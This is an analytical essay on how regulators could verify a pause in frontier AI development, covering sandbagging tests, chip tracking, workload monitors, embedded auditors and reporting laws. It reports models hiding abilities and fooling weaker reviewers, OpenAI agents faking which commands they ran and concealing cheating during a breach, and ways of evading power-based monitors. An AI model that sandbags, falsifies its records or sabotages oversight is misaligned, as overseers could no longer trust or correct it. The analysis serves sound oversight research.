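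Scher suggests that companies keep training records, consisting of meeting notes, code changes and logs of chip activity, and hand over selected ones on request. Inspectors could compare these with the products the company releases. A cryptographically signed ledger of the company's code could make later changes easier to detect. Scher considers these records weaker evidence than auditors inside the company would provide, because the company still decides what goes into them.

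The AI Futures Project thinks that sandbagging on tests of AI research ability "seems likely to be detectable". It proposes that testers fine-tune the models on AI research tasks and that AI systems review all of a company's AI research for signs that the company trained a model to underperform.

There is good evidence that fine-tuning can recover abilities a model hides. In a study by researchers from MATS, Redwood Research, Oxford and Anthropic, testers used much weaker AI systems to help retrain a model that hid its abilities. They recovered 88% to 99% of its full performance by combining two training methods, according to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models*. Reinforcement learning alone, which rewarded the model for answers a weaker system approved, mostly failed because the model learned to fool that system.

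However, those tasks were mathematics, science and programming problems with verifiable answers, which are rare in open-ended research. In Taylor and colleagues' game, fine-tuning a model on tasks other than the one it was sandbagging on didn't reveal its hidden ability, so testers who chose the wrong examples could miss it.

The proposed review of research could catch a developer that arranged the sandbagging, because that would leave traces in its code and experiments, provided the developer handed over all of them. But if a model underperformed of its own accord, there might be no training in sandbagging to find. The AI reviewers could also make mistakes or, as Scher warns, sabotage the review.

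OpenAI's admission about Astra doesn't contradict the AI Futures Project, because it concerned monitoring the model's reasoning and actions without trying to retrain it. The project is probably right when testers can fine-tune the model on suitable tasks and have honest records to compare. But a company intent on deceiving the regulator would have good reason to withhold the model or the records.

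## Checking what the chips are doing

A company that withholds a model from testers still needs chips to run it. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, which the company must buy or rent, house and supply with power. Each step leaves records with somebody else, such as a chip supplier, a cloud provider or an electricity company.

Chips are easier to track than the other inputs to AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that electricity has many uses besides AI, and that data and algorithms take up almost no space. This working paper from the research organisation RAND draws on 18 expert interviews but has not had formal peer review. It deals only with work that uses thousands of chips for several months. At that scale, a regulator has to confirm that the company's declared work is real and permitted, that its known chips are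 doing nothing else, and that it has no hidden chips. A company would cheat wherever it was least likely to get caught, so close monitoring of known data centres achieves little if nobody looks for unknown ones.

### Locating the chips

The regulator could start with a register of who owns which chips and where they are, and compare it with suppliers' sales records. Baker and colleagues suggest tracing random samples of chips from factory to destruction, using inspections, cameras and hard-to-forge serial numbers. Chips sold before the register existed would be harder to trace. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023.

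Sampling works well against a large diversion. Suppose a company has 1,000,000 registered chips and has secretly moved 50,000 of them to another site. An inspector who checks 60 chips at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If the company has moved only 1,000 chips, the inspector needs to check about 3,000 for the same chance. If it has moved eight, the inspector needs to check about 312,000, and the company could plausibly say that the eight missing chips had broken.

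Chips that never entered the register have to be found another way. Satellite and infrared images can reveal large data centres, but they may miss one that is underground or underwater. Companies can also spread training over many smaller sites. But hiding a data centre is risky, because few contractors know how to build one underwater, and their staff might talk.

### Telling training from inference

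Once the regulator has found a chip, it needs to know whether the chip is idle, serving customers or training a model. The table compares five ways to check or restrict what chips do.

| Method | What the regulator receives | What the company could still hide | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload classification | Readings of power, memory use or temperature | What the work is for, and some disguised training | Tested on single chips and on servers with up to eight |
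| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | Work on untapped links, or in traffic it has encrypted | A pilot is under way |
| Secured-chip attestations | Signed statements of what each chip ran | Potentially anything, if it can break the chip's security | Basic features exist, but their security record is mixed |
| Recomputing samples | Evidence that declared work produces the declared result | Work it never declared | A pilot is under way |
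| Limiting chips to inference | Assurance that the chips can't train | Internal use of existing models, and data saved for later training | Mostly proposals |

The simplest measurement is how much power the chips use. If a company is hiding work, its declared jobs may run more slowly than they should, or its chips may draw more power than those jobs need. But to detect either, the regulator must know how fast an efficient job would run and how much power it would take, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. Kimpson, Baker and Graham also found that power readings put only a weak limit on how much computation could be hidden, which is another reason not to rely on total power use.

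The pattern of power use over time reveals more about whether a chip is training a model or answering questions. When a model answers a question, the chip makes a forward pass, running the input through the model's layers. In training, the chip also makes a backward pass to work out how the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) should change, and then updates them. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and the update can leave a short dip in power use.

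In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, but this fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads, which were of kinds absent from its training data. A company that owns the chips also controls the software that reports the readings, so it could send false ones. Rahman and Tajdari assume that some protection built into the hardware would prevent this.

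A regulator could instead attach its own sensor. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of an H200, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips. From five-second recordings, they separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that the classifier hadn't been trained on. They also tried four ways of disguising training, and tested each one with a classifier that had been trained only on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises. Under the fourth it caught 48% to 88%, depending on the model, and at least 98% once they added a rule for detecting the weight update. The disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69%, so a company would lose much of what it hoped to gain by hiding the run. However, the regulator would need physical access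 to the chips, and probably inspectors permanently on site.

Both classifiers had to learn from examples of training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that instead records the permitted work and raises an alarm at anything that looks different. It detected all 188 episodes of hidden training that Kimpson had inserted into declared inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate from, but if 10,000 chips each produced false alarms that often, inspectors would face more than 1,100 an hour. They could ignore isolated alarms and look for many at once, since a frontier training run needs thousands of chips.

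The monitor also depends on a recording that includes all the permitted work and nothing else. If inspectors leave out a permitted activity, the monitor may raise alarms almost constantly, and they will realise that something is wrong. But if the company secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can treat training as normal and give no warning. Inspectors can check the monitor by running some training themselves, but in one of Kimpson's tests a corrupted monitor still recognised ordinary training while missing training that ran alongside inference. Inspectors would therefore need to control the chip while making the recording.

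These results are promising, but a working system is still a long way off. Both probe studies used a single H200. Kimpson's tests used a model that was tiny by frontier standards, and didn't include a company that changed how it disguised its work in response to the monitor. Another approach is to set the chip small tasks and look for delays that suggest it is busy with other work. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) found that such measurements can show patterns of use even when the regulator trusts neither the chip nor the computer controlling it.

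Even a perfect classifier wouldn't show whom the inference was for. A chip does much the same work whether the model is answering a customer or writing code for the company's researchers. If a rule allowed only external inference, the regulator would still have to compare chip use with customer traffic and billing records.

### Confirming which model is running

Some pause designs depend on which model a chip runs. Under the nine-month rule, for example, the regulator needs to know that the researchers are using an old enough model.

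The company could declare the code, data and results of a job, and the regulator could rerun randomly chosen segments on chips it trusts. If the results roughly matched, the company probably did what it declared. The same method can check whether a particular model produced a particular answer. A company might still be able to fabricate records that pass the check, so Baker and colleagues call for further tests of the company's data and code. Recomputing also can't detect undeclared jobs, so they combine it with sensors that measure whether the declared jobs account for all the chips' activity.

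Network taps could help with both problems. They copy a sample of the data passing between chips or servers, so that the regulator can compare it with what the declared job should have sent. Tapping every link between chips would require manufacturers to redesign some of the hardware around the chips, while taps placed farther from the chips would miss some of the traffic. If the traffic is encrypted, the regulator also needs the key. The traffic could contain trade secrets, so the analysis might have to run on secured machines that show the regulator little more than whether the company complied.

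The hardware firm Amodo is building a pilot system that combines taps with recomputation on a rack of H200s. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the start-up Lucid Computing is also running a testbed of servers with H100s, an earlier Nvidia chip. A government-funded team controls the test plan there, tries to defeat the monitoring, and publishes both the failures and the successes. This is a sensible test, since a company under a pause would also be trying to defeat the monitoring. But Amodo was describing work in progress and gave no results. Amodo also hosts the H200s used in both probe studies, so tests by people with less of a stake in the technology would be useful.

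A chip could also produce signed records of its own work, which could give the most precise account of what it did. A feature called secure boot makes a chip run only approved system software, and that software could log each job and sign a statement of the code and data used. Related features let a regulator test a model without seeing its weights, and Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic.

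However, the account is worthless if the company can defeat the chip's security. Baker and colleagues describe several cases in which individual researchers with small budgets broke the security features of leading manufacturers' chips. Hardware faults usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Finally, the regulator could prevent the chips from doing forbidden work. For instance, a sealed server might slow down unless the regulator periodically confirmed that its owner was complying. Scher considers chips that run only approved models. A list of approved models is safer than a list of banned ones, because nobody can reliably prove that an unlisted model is incapable of AI research. An approved list would suit the nine-month rule, since the regulator could add each model when it became old enough. But similar technology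 for preventing people from copying films and software has a poor record. These controls would also give whoever operated them the power to shut down a company, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

### What a company can discover with eight chips

All of this monitoring is best suited to large training runs, and research can take far fewer chips.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 innovations that went into two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A cap of eight H100s would still have allowed about half of them. Eight H100s cost roughly $240,000 at the price above, which a small company could afford. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from experiments on hardware with less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100.

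These figures probably understate what the researchers used, because Barnett could count only published experiments, which left out most failed attempts. He also had no data on the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But the researchers weren't working under a cap, and with one they might have run smaller experiments or run the same hardware for longer. Newer innovations do take more computing, but if the trend continued, the typical innovation in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s, still a small fraction of what a frontier company owns.

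The best evidence on the other side is that small experiments can mislead researchers. Scher cites industry researchers who report that many ideas work in small experiments but not in large ones, and a study that found that the benefits of several of the most important innovations varied with scale. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also notes that having more compute lets researchers test more ideas. A secret laboratory with eight chips might therefore produce a long list of promising methods without learning which would improve a frontier model. To find out, it would need a much larger cluster, which a regulator has a better chance of seeing.

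This limits what a company could gain during a complete halt on training, but the company could save its list and test the methods when the pause ended. Under the 70/25 floors, it might not have to wait. The company in the earlier example could use 50,000 chips for capability research, enough to test many ideas at scale. The chips would all be doing permitted work, so monitoring them would reveal no violation. If the order also banned certain research, inspectors could examine the training on large clusters for unfamiliar methods, as Scher proposes. A company would then risk exposing a secret discovery when it tried to use it.

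Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed for a dangerous training run, so the regulator has to look for smaller groups of chips. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. If this continued through a two-year pause, a training run that once took 10,000 chips would take about 1,100. Restricting research should slow the decline, but a regulator that kept its original threshold might eventually miss dangerous training runs. Baker and colleagues doubt that anyone could prevent such runs indefinitely, and see verification mainly as a way to gain time to prepare defences.

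### Companies at home and states abroad

The AI Futures Project thinks that auditors inside the companies, backed by government enforcement, should be enough for a pause within the United States. It believes the government could impose one with almost no preparation. Attestations produced by software could provide further assurance, and the group thinks companies would be unlikely to defeat them by tampering with hardware in their own data centres.

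This judgment is reasonable for large training runs. The US government can demand records from chip suppliers and cloud providers, search buildings and prosecute people who lie. A company that wanted a secret data centre would have to involve suppliers and builders who could go to prison for helping. Scher guesses that making frontier research a crime would cut effort on it to between 1% and 10% of its former level. That estimate is speculative, but most investors and employees would probably avoid a project that could get them arrested. The government would have much more trouble finding a few researchers with eight chips, and auditors could easily miss them too.

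A foreign state could protect a secret project instead of prosecuting it. It might control the builders, the power company and the police, much as the Soviet Union controlled its whaling fleets and their inspectors. It could also tamper with chips before they reached the data centre, or use its intelligence services to help modify monitoring equipment. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for an international agreement. The AI Futures Project warns of "dark compute", meaning unmonitored chips, and therefore wants governments to develop network taps and ways to restrict existing chips to inference. If these weren't ready when an agreement began, each country might have to turn off most of its AI chips for a time.

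Two things could make a domestic pause more like an international one. An American company might use a subsidiary's or cloud provider's chips in a country that didn't enforce the pause, where American inspectors couldn't check them. The US government might also stop wanting to catch violations, for instance if it feared losing to China and privately encouraged a company to continue. Auditors who answered to that government would then be little help, and other countries would have good reason to demand monitoring that didn't depend on it.

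Automation could also weaken the case for relying on auditors and witnesses. OpenAI credited 287 of its own people for work on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 for work on its first Gemini models. If AI systems did most of that work, a secret project might involve only a few people, and evidence from the chips would matter more. Proof that a company had tampered with its own hardware would also matter more, because the AI Futures Project's confidence in software attestations depends on companies not tampering.

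Better technology could make an international pause easier to trust. The most useful evidence would be a test in which a well-funded team tried for months to hide training on a cluster of thousands of chips, and independent inspectors detected the training without too many false alarms. A successful test would reassure governments only about the data centres they knew of. To trust the pause as a whole, they would also need to account for nearly all the chips already sold.

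## Inspectors and auditors inside the company

Inspectors could account for every large cluster of chips and still miss small experiments, better training data that the company had paid experts to write, and ideas that its researchers were saving until the pause ended. Inspectors and auditors inside the company would have a better chance of finding these, because research leaves other traces. Scher points out that researchers benefit from recording their ideas and experiments, which often creates a paper trail. A data project also needs contractors, invoices and somebody to check the answers. Saved ideas are the hardest to find, since a good one may fit in a paragraph, but researchers usually discuss an idea before deciding it is worth keeping. An auditor might notice that ideas were being held back by reading the same documents as the researchers and asking why a senior team had produced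 nothing for six months.

### What inspectors could examine

Scher lists 12 measures for "declared" organisations, meaning companies that could plausibly do forbidden research, have identified themselves to the inspectors and have accepted monitoring. Scher informally weighs the measures' costs and benefits, and ranks AI-assisted code review first and resident auditors second.

In a code review, an AI system screens the company's code, experiment logs and research documents for forbidden work. It could report only that a piece of code contains a new training algorithm, for example, so that inspectors don't need to see the algorithm. Suppose a company runs 10,000 experiments in a month and ten are forbidden. An auditor who reads 200 at random has about an 18% chance of seeing at least one of the ten. An AI reviewer that catches 80% of forbidden experiments and wrongly flags 2% of the rest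 would flag about 208, and an auditor who read those would find about eight of the ten.

I made up those error rates, and a company trying to cheat would make them worse. The company could keep the forbidden code off the systems that the AI reviews or, if it had a copy of that AI, rewrite the code until it passed. Scher adds that inspectors would have trouble confirming that the right review happens every time.

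Resident auditors would work at the company full-time and, unlike software, could follow up an odd answer or ask a second person the same question. A determined company would run the forbidden project with a few people who met elsewhere and used their own devices. (The Soviet whalers needed their observer gone for only half an hour.) Scher proposes monitoring software on work devices and, if that isn't enough, secured workplaces without personal devices. These measures would make cheating less convenient but also subject many honest researchers to surveillance, and a small team could still talk at somebody's house.

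The regulator could also require researchers to register their plans before starting. This would mainly prevent accidental violations, but it would also make it harder for a company caught doing unregistered research to claim that it misunderstood the rules. A company could register something harmless and do something else, so auditors would have to compare the plans with the code. Even honest plans can be misleading, since nobody can reliably predict where research will lead. A team that set out to make a model cheaper to run might discover a better way to train one.

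Scher's list also includes record-keeping, which came up earlier as a check on capability tests. A company can defeat it by not writing things down or by keeping a second set of records. If inspectors chose the dates and teams at short notice, the company would have less time to hide evidence.

The cheapest measure is a signed statement in which five or more employees from different divisions periodically declare that no forbidden research is under way or planned. Scher thinks this would be ineffective against a highly competent adversary. The company could pick five people who didn't know about the research. Cruise's paralegal, for example, could have signed a similar statement about his crash report in good faith. The statement would be stronger evidence if the regulator chose who signed it.

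Scher concludes that automated methods would be the best way to monitor declared companies, with humans stepping in when the software flags something. That is probably right for work on a company's own systems, since there is far too much of it for people to read. But someone still has to check whether the company is doing work that the software doesn't monitor.

### The nuclear model

The United States already has resident inspectors in the nuclear power industry. Since 1978, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed its own employees full-time at every American plant to observe daily operations and verify compliance. Federal rules require a plant to give these inspectors immediate access, equal to that of its regular employees, and forbid its staff to warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived.

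Resident inspectors don't catch everything. The commission wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of 2001 so that workers could check the reactor for cracks, but the operator persuaded it to wait until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin metal lining. The plant's resident inspectors hadn't found the hole. In 2006 the operator admitted that its employees had knowingly given the commission false information to win the delay, and it paid $28 million.

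An AI company would be harder to inspect than a reactor. A reactor stays in one place and does much the same thing for decades, and inspectors can check its readings against written operating limits. A frontier AI company changes its methods from month to month, its researchers can do much of their work from a laptop, and nobody has agreed on equivalent limits. A new training method might also be worth billions of dollars to a rival, whereas a power company loses little if an inspector learns how its plant works. AI agents may soon do most of the research, producing more than a resident inspector could follow unaided.

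### Six days at OpenAI

Three outsiders encountered that last problem in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI let them study how its agents had behaved in the Hugging Face breach. Two worked for METR, and the third, from Redwood Research, joined them as a contractor. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presents their findings and the terms of their access.

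OpenAI set the period they could investigate, June 26 to July 13. Nearly all the transcripts they reviewed dated from July 7 or later, so in practice they covered about a week. The scope excluded earlier incidents in training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation and planned fixes. That helps explain why in September senators were still asking when OpenAI had learned of the agents' misbehaviour.

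The investigators first had two days on site, at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days, to clear up questions about the data and give them a fuller set of transcripts. The investigators had thought "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the agents' messages, was a stage of a project. They learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name, and without the extra days they might have published the mistake.

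They had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long transcripts to review, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable". Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

The transcripts were not fully trustworthy. OpenAI's agents had learned to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another, and the investigators found this, on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The agents' reasoning could also be sincere but mistaken. They worked hard to hide their cheating from a check that, as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built. An AI reviewer that believed everything it read would have misreported both the commands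 and the check. This is a concern for Scher's favoured method, because agents like these may increasingly write a company's research logs.

OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It limited the public report to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. But the investigators said that, except where they noted it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI also gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and they found the company very forthcoming.

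OpenAI did its own investigation and had outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validate its key findings. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the METR and Redwood assessment informed the company's analysis. The three investigators didn't see the report before it came out, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

The outside reviewers knew that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They acknowledged in a footnote that this had affected judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. A nuclear inspector doesn't have this worry, because a plant's operator can't refuse the next visit.

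### What followed the September pledges

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, *Who Can Say No?*, 2026). By late November, both companies had announced their first evaluators, on very different terms.

| Evaluator | Company | What it may examine | What it may publish |
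|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Internal systems, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors can | Its findings, without approval but with narrow redactions |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Faculty, Accenture's AI business | Anthropic | Model tests and safeguards, with less access than METR | Less than METR |
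| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for four months | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Unclear |
| Transluce, an AI research lab | OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests, for six weeks | Findings, but not about models used only internally |
| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | OpenAI | Internal models and training runs | Some findings, though its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

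METR's position at Anthropic comes closest to the pledge. Six METR staff have company laptops and office space, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings on its risks, incidents and practices, and they can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the six as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which cites TechCrunch.

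Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits. Excluding architecture would be a problem in a pause, because if a company had secretly found a more efficient design, the discovery might well be in the architecture. METR can judge most of the dangers of a finished model without seeing its architecture, but an auditor enforcing limits on research would need to see it.

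OpenAI's terms are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company. The team may speak freely only with employees OpenAI approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). They can't publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, but they can say if OpenAI declines to confirm something. None of the four groups can read the company's internal Slack messages.

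These rules would make it difficult to find something that OpenAI wanted to hide. An employee who knew about a forbidden experiment might not be on the approved list, and an auditor who asked to add that name would be revealing where the inquiry was heading. Mikita Balesni, one of the safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired, said he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and had asked colleagues why, given Altman's promise. Nobody had a good answer, he said. (Balesni has his own dispute with the company, but the published terms bear out much of what he describes.)

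OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents the work as a pilot. OpenAI and Transluce already plan to do a second assessment in early 2027, with access to more models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi credits the company with choosing credible partners without being forced to. He still concludes that the programme doesn't fulfil Altman's pledge, which is hard to dispute.

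He also notes that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. They are studying how models behave, so they would discover a hidden training run only by luck. METR has a wider brief at Anthropic, but it is assessing risk there, not compliance with an order. A regulator could use the laptops, desks and security procedures that both companies have set up, but it would have to give the auditors a different job.

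It is also unclear whether any of these evaluators may take a finding to the government before publishing it. In a pause they would need to, because a company could already have profited from a breach by the time a report revealed it four months later. None of them can halt a company's work, either. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that outsiders at most labs can only ask, warn or publish, which they don't count as control. Anthropic compares its arrangement with the examiners whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks. But a bank doesn't choose its examiners, and they report to an authority that can give the bank orders.

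### Who the auditors depend on

Anthropic pays Accenture for Faculty's work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators has argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture might still do excellent work, but a harsh report could cost it more than the evaluation fee, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether a mild report was accurate or merely tactful.

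Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Anthropic plans for non-profits to use their own funding. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the August investigation, but it used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It could afford to lose that subsidy, having raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. However, METR couldn't do its work without the companies' permission, and the footnote about redactions suggests that this dependence can matter even without payment.

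The nuclear industry avoids the payment problem by having plants pay fees to the commission, which hires the inspectors and decides where to send them. AI companies could likewise fund their auditors without choosing them. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with only about five frontier companies to cover, government-run assessments could be faster than building a private industry of assessors, and more independent. Government assessors would be independent of the companies, but they would need protection from the kind of political pressure that critics fear at CAISSI, the government's testing agency.

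The prospect of a job can also influence auditors, and is a subtler problem than fees. Scher roughly estimates that tens of thousands of people could be relevant to frontier AI research, and far fewer have the experience to audit it. Many of the best candidates have worked for one of these companies or might like to, and an auditor who hopes to work for a company has a reason to be lenient with it. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A long cooling-off period is safer but discourages good people from becoming auditors, especially when the companies can offer shares. The regulator could pay auditors more and rotate them between companies before they become too friendly with the people they inspect.

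Rotation makes secrets harder to protect, though. An auditor who had spent six months at each of three companies would know things about each that the other two would want to know. The companies' concern is partly justified. Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks, and that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to its models' risks. Outside organisations may also be easier to hack. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to public models. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but an organisation with staff inside several frontier companies would be a much more attractive target.

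Confidentiality rules can reduce this risk, but some of them also let the company control the findings. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve what METR published. Under a pause, a company could reasonably keep its training methods out of public reports, but it shouldn't be able to keep them from the regulator or decide when the regulator hears about a breach. Auditors could be required to work only on company machines, as in several of these pilots, and could face prosecution for selling what they learned.

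Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites under a 1987 agreement, so even bitter rivals can accept inspection of sensitive places. Those inspectors could count missiles without learning how to build one, but an auditor deciding whether a training method is forbidden may have to understand the method, and would keep that knowledge after leaving.

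## Legal duties, penalties and whistleblowers

Outside evaluators can see only what a company agrees to show them, but a legal duty to report applies whether or not the company agrees. The table lists the five laws that come closest to what a pause would need, as they stood in December 2026, though none was written with a pause in mind.

| Law | What a company must tell officials | Maximum penalty | Start date |
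|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Whatever the European Commission requests to check compliance; serious incidents, without undue delay | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties: August 2025. Fines: August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk; summaries of its risk assessments of internal models | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
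| New York's RAISE Act | The same incidents, but within 72 hours; the same summaries | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | The same as New York, plus the report of a yearly outside audit | The same as New York | January 1, 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| US false-statements law | Nothing, but what it tells federal officials must be true | For a company, $500,000 or twice the gain or loss; for a person, usually up to five years in prison | Long in force |

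The European Commission has the strongest powers. *Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets it demand a developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. The developer's lawyers may answer, but the developer remains fully responsible if they leave something out. *Article 101* allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and for refusing to let the Commission evaluate a model. Negligence is enough for a fine, so the Commission would not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive it.

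But the EU's rules largely don't cover the models that matter most in a pause. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* says the Act excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market. The Next Web points out that OpenAI described the main model in the Hugging Face breach as an internal research model it had never released. OpenAI has signed an EU code of practice that allows five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Nobody has shown that its agents stole anything from the German wiki or did measurable harm there, so it isn't clear that either deadline applied.

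The three state laws share most of their wording. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that has trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations must publish a safety framework and follow it. The company also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.

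The deadlines differ in a way that would have mattered in 2026. California's 15 days start when a company discovers an incident. Under New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the company has 72 hours from learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. It couldn't spend four weeks validating the facts, as OpenAI did with the Medicare breach. (That breach hurt nobody, though, so it probably wouldn't have counted as a critical safety incident.)

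Illinois will be the first state to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor will check whether a company has followed its own framework, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. But under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the company may redact trade secrets even from the copy it gives the state.

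None of the state laws requires a company to report how many chips it has, what they are computing or what its researchers have discovered. A company that lied about its chips might not even be making a false statement about catastrophic risk.

The federal false-statements law, Section 1001 of the criminal code, makes it a crime to knowingly make a material false statement on any subject within a federal agency's responsibilities, even in a voluntary answer. It also covers deliberate concealment, but courts have generally required prosecutors to show that the defendant had a duty to disclose the fact. A company that never mentioned a more efficient training method would therefore probably not have broken this law unless the pause order required it to report such discoveries. An order that listed what companies must report could turn many omissions into crimes.

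### What the penalties would deter

Suppose a company with $60 billion in yearly revenue would gain $3 billion by deceiving the regulator into ending a pause early. The table applies the earlier deterrence formula to three maximum penalties, ignoring every other loss.

| Maximum penalty | Amount | Detection probability needed if the company loses the gain when caught | If it keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
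| One violation of SB 53 | $1 million | 99.97% | No probability is high enough |
| 3% of turnover, as in the EU | $1.8 billion | 62.5% | No probability is high enough |
| Twice the gain, under federal law | $6 billion | 33.3% | 50% |

The company earns $1 million about every nine minutes. The regulator would have to catch and prove all but one in 3,000 such deceptions for a fine of that size to deter it. Larger state penalties wouldn't have helped much. Lawmakers cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes cuts in New York from $10 million and $30 million. Even a $30 million fine would deter the company only if the chance of detection were 99%. A prosecutor could allege several violations, but matching the European fine would take 1,800 of them.

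A fine of 3% of turnover is a serious deterrent, but it is too small if the regulator has only a 50% chance of catching the company. The fine would then need to be 5% of turnover, or 15% if the chance were 25%.

The company would probably keep some of the gain even after being caught, since the regulator couldn't easily recover the money from weeks of extra sales. If it kept the whole gain, it would be $1.2 billion better off after paying the European fine, even if detection were certain.

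The federal fine looks the most useful of the three because only it grows with the gain, but it would also be the hardest to impose. Prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the company knowingly lied, and under a 2012 Supreme Court ruling a jury would have to find the facts that set the size of the fine. It would be difficult to show that a lie about training runs was worth $3 billion when the company might have got permission to resume a month later anyway. The judge could also refuse to impose the larger fine if calculating the gain would complicate sentencing too much. The company might then pay $500,000, as Cruise did.

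Losing access to a market may deter a company more than any fine. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that refuses. If a fifth of the company's revenue came from the EU, a three-month withdrawal that stopped all of that revenue would cost it $3 billion. Adding this loss to the fine would lower the required detection probability from 62.5% to about 38%.

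### Two disputes about California's law

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking SB 53. OpenAI's framework required safeguards for such models against sabotage, deception and hidden abilities. The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

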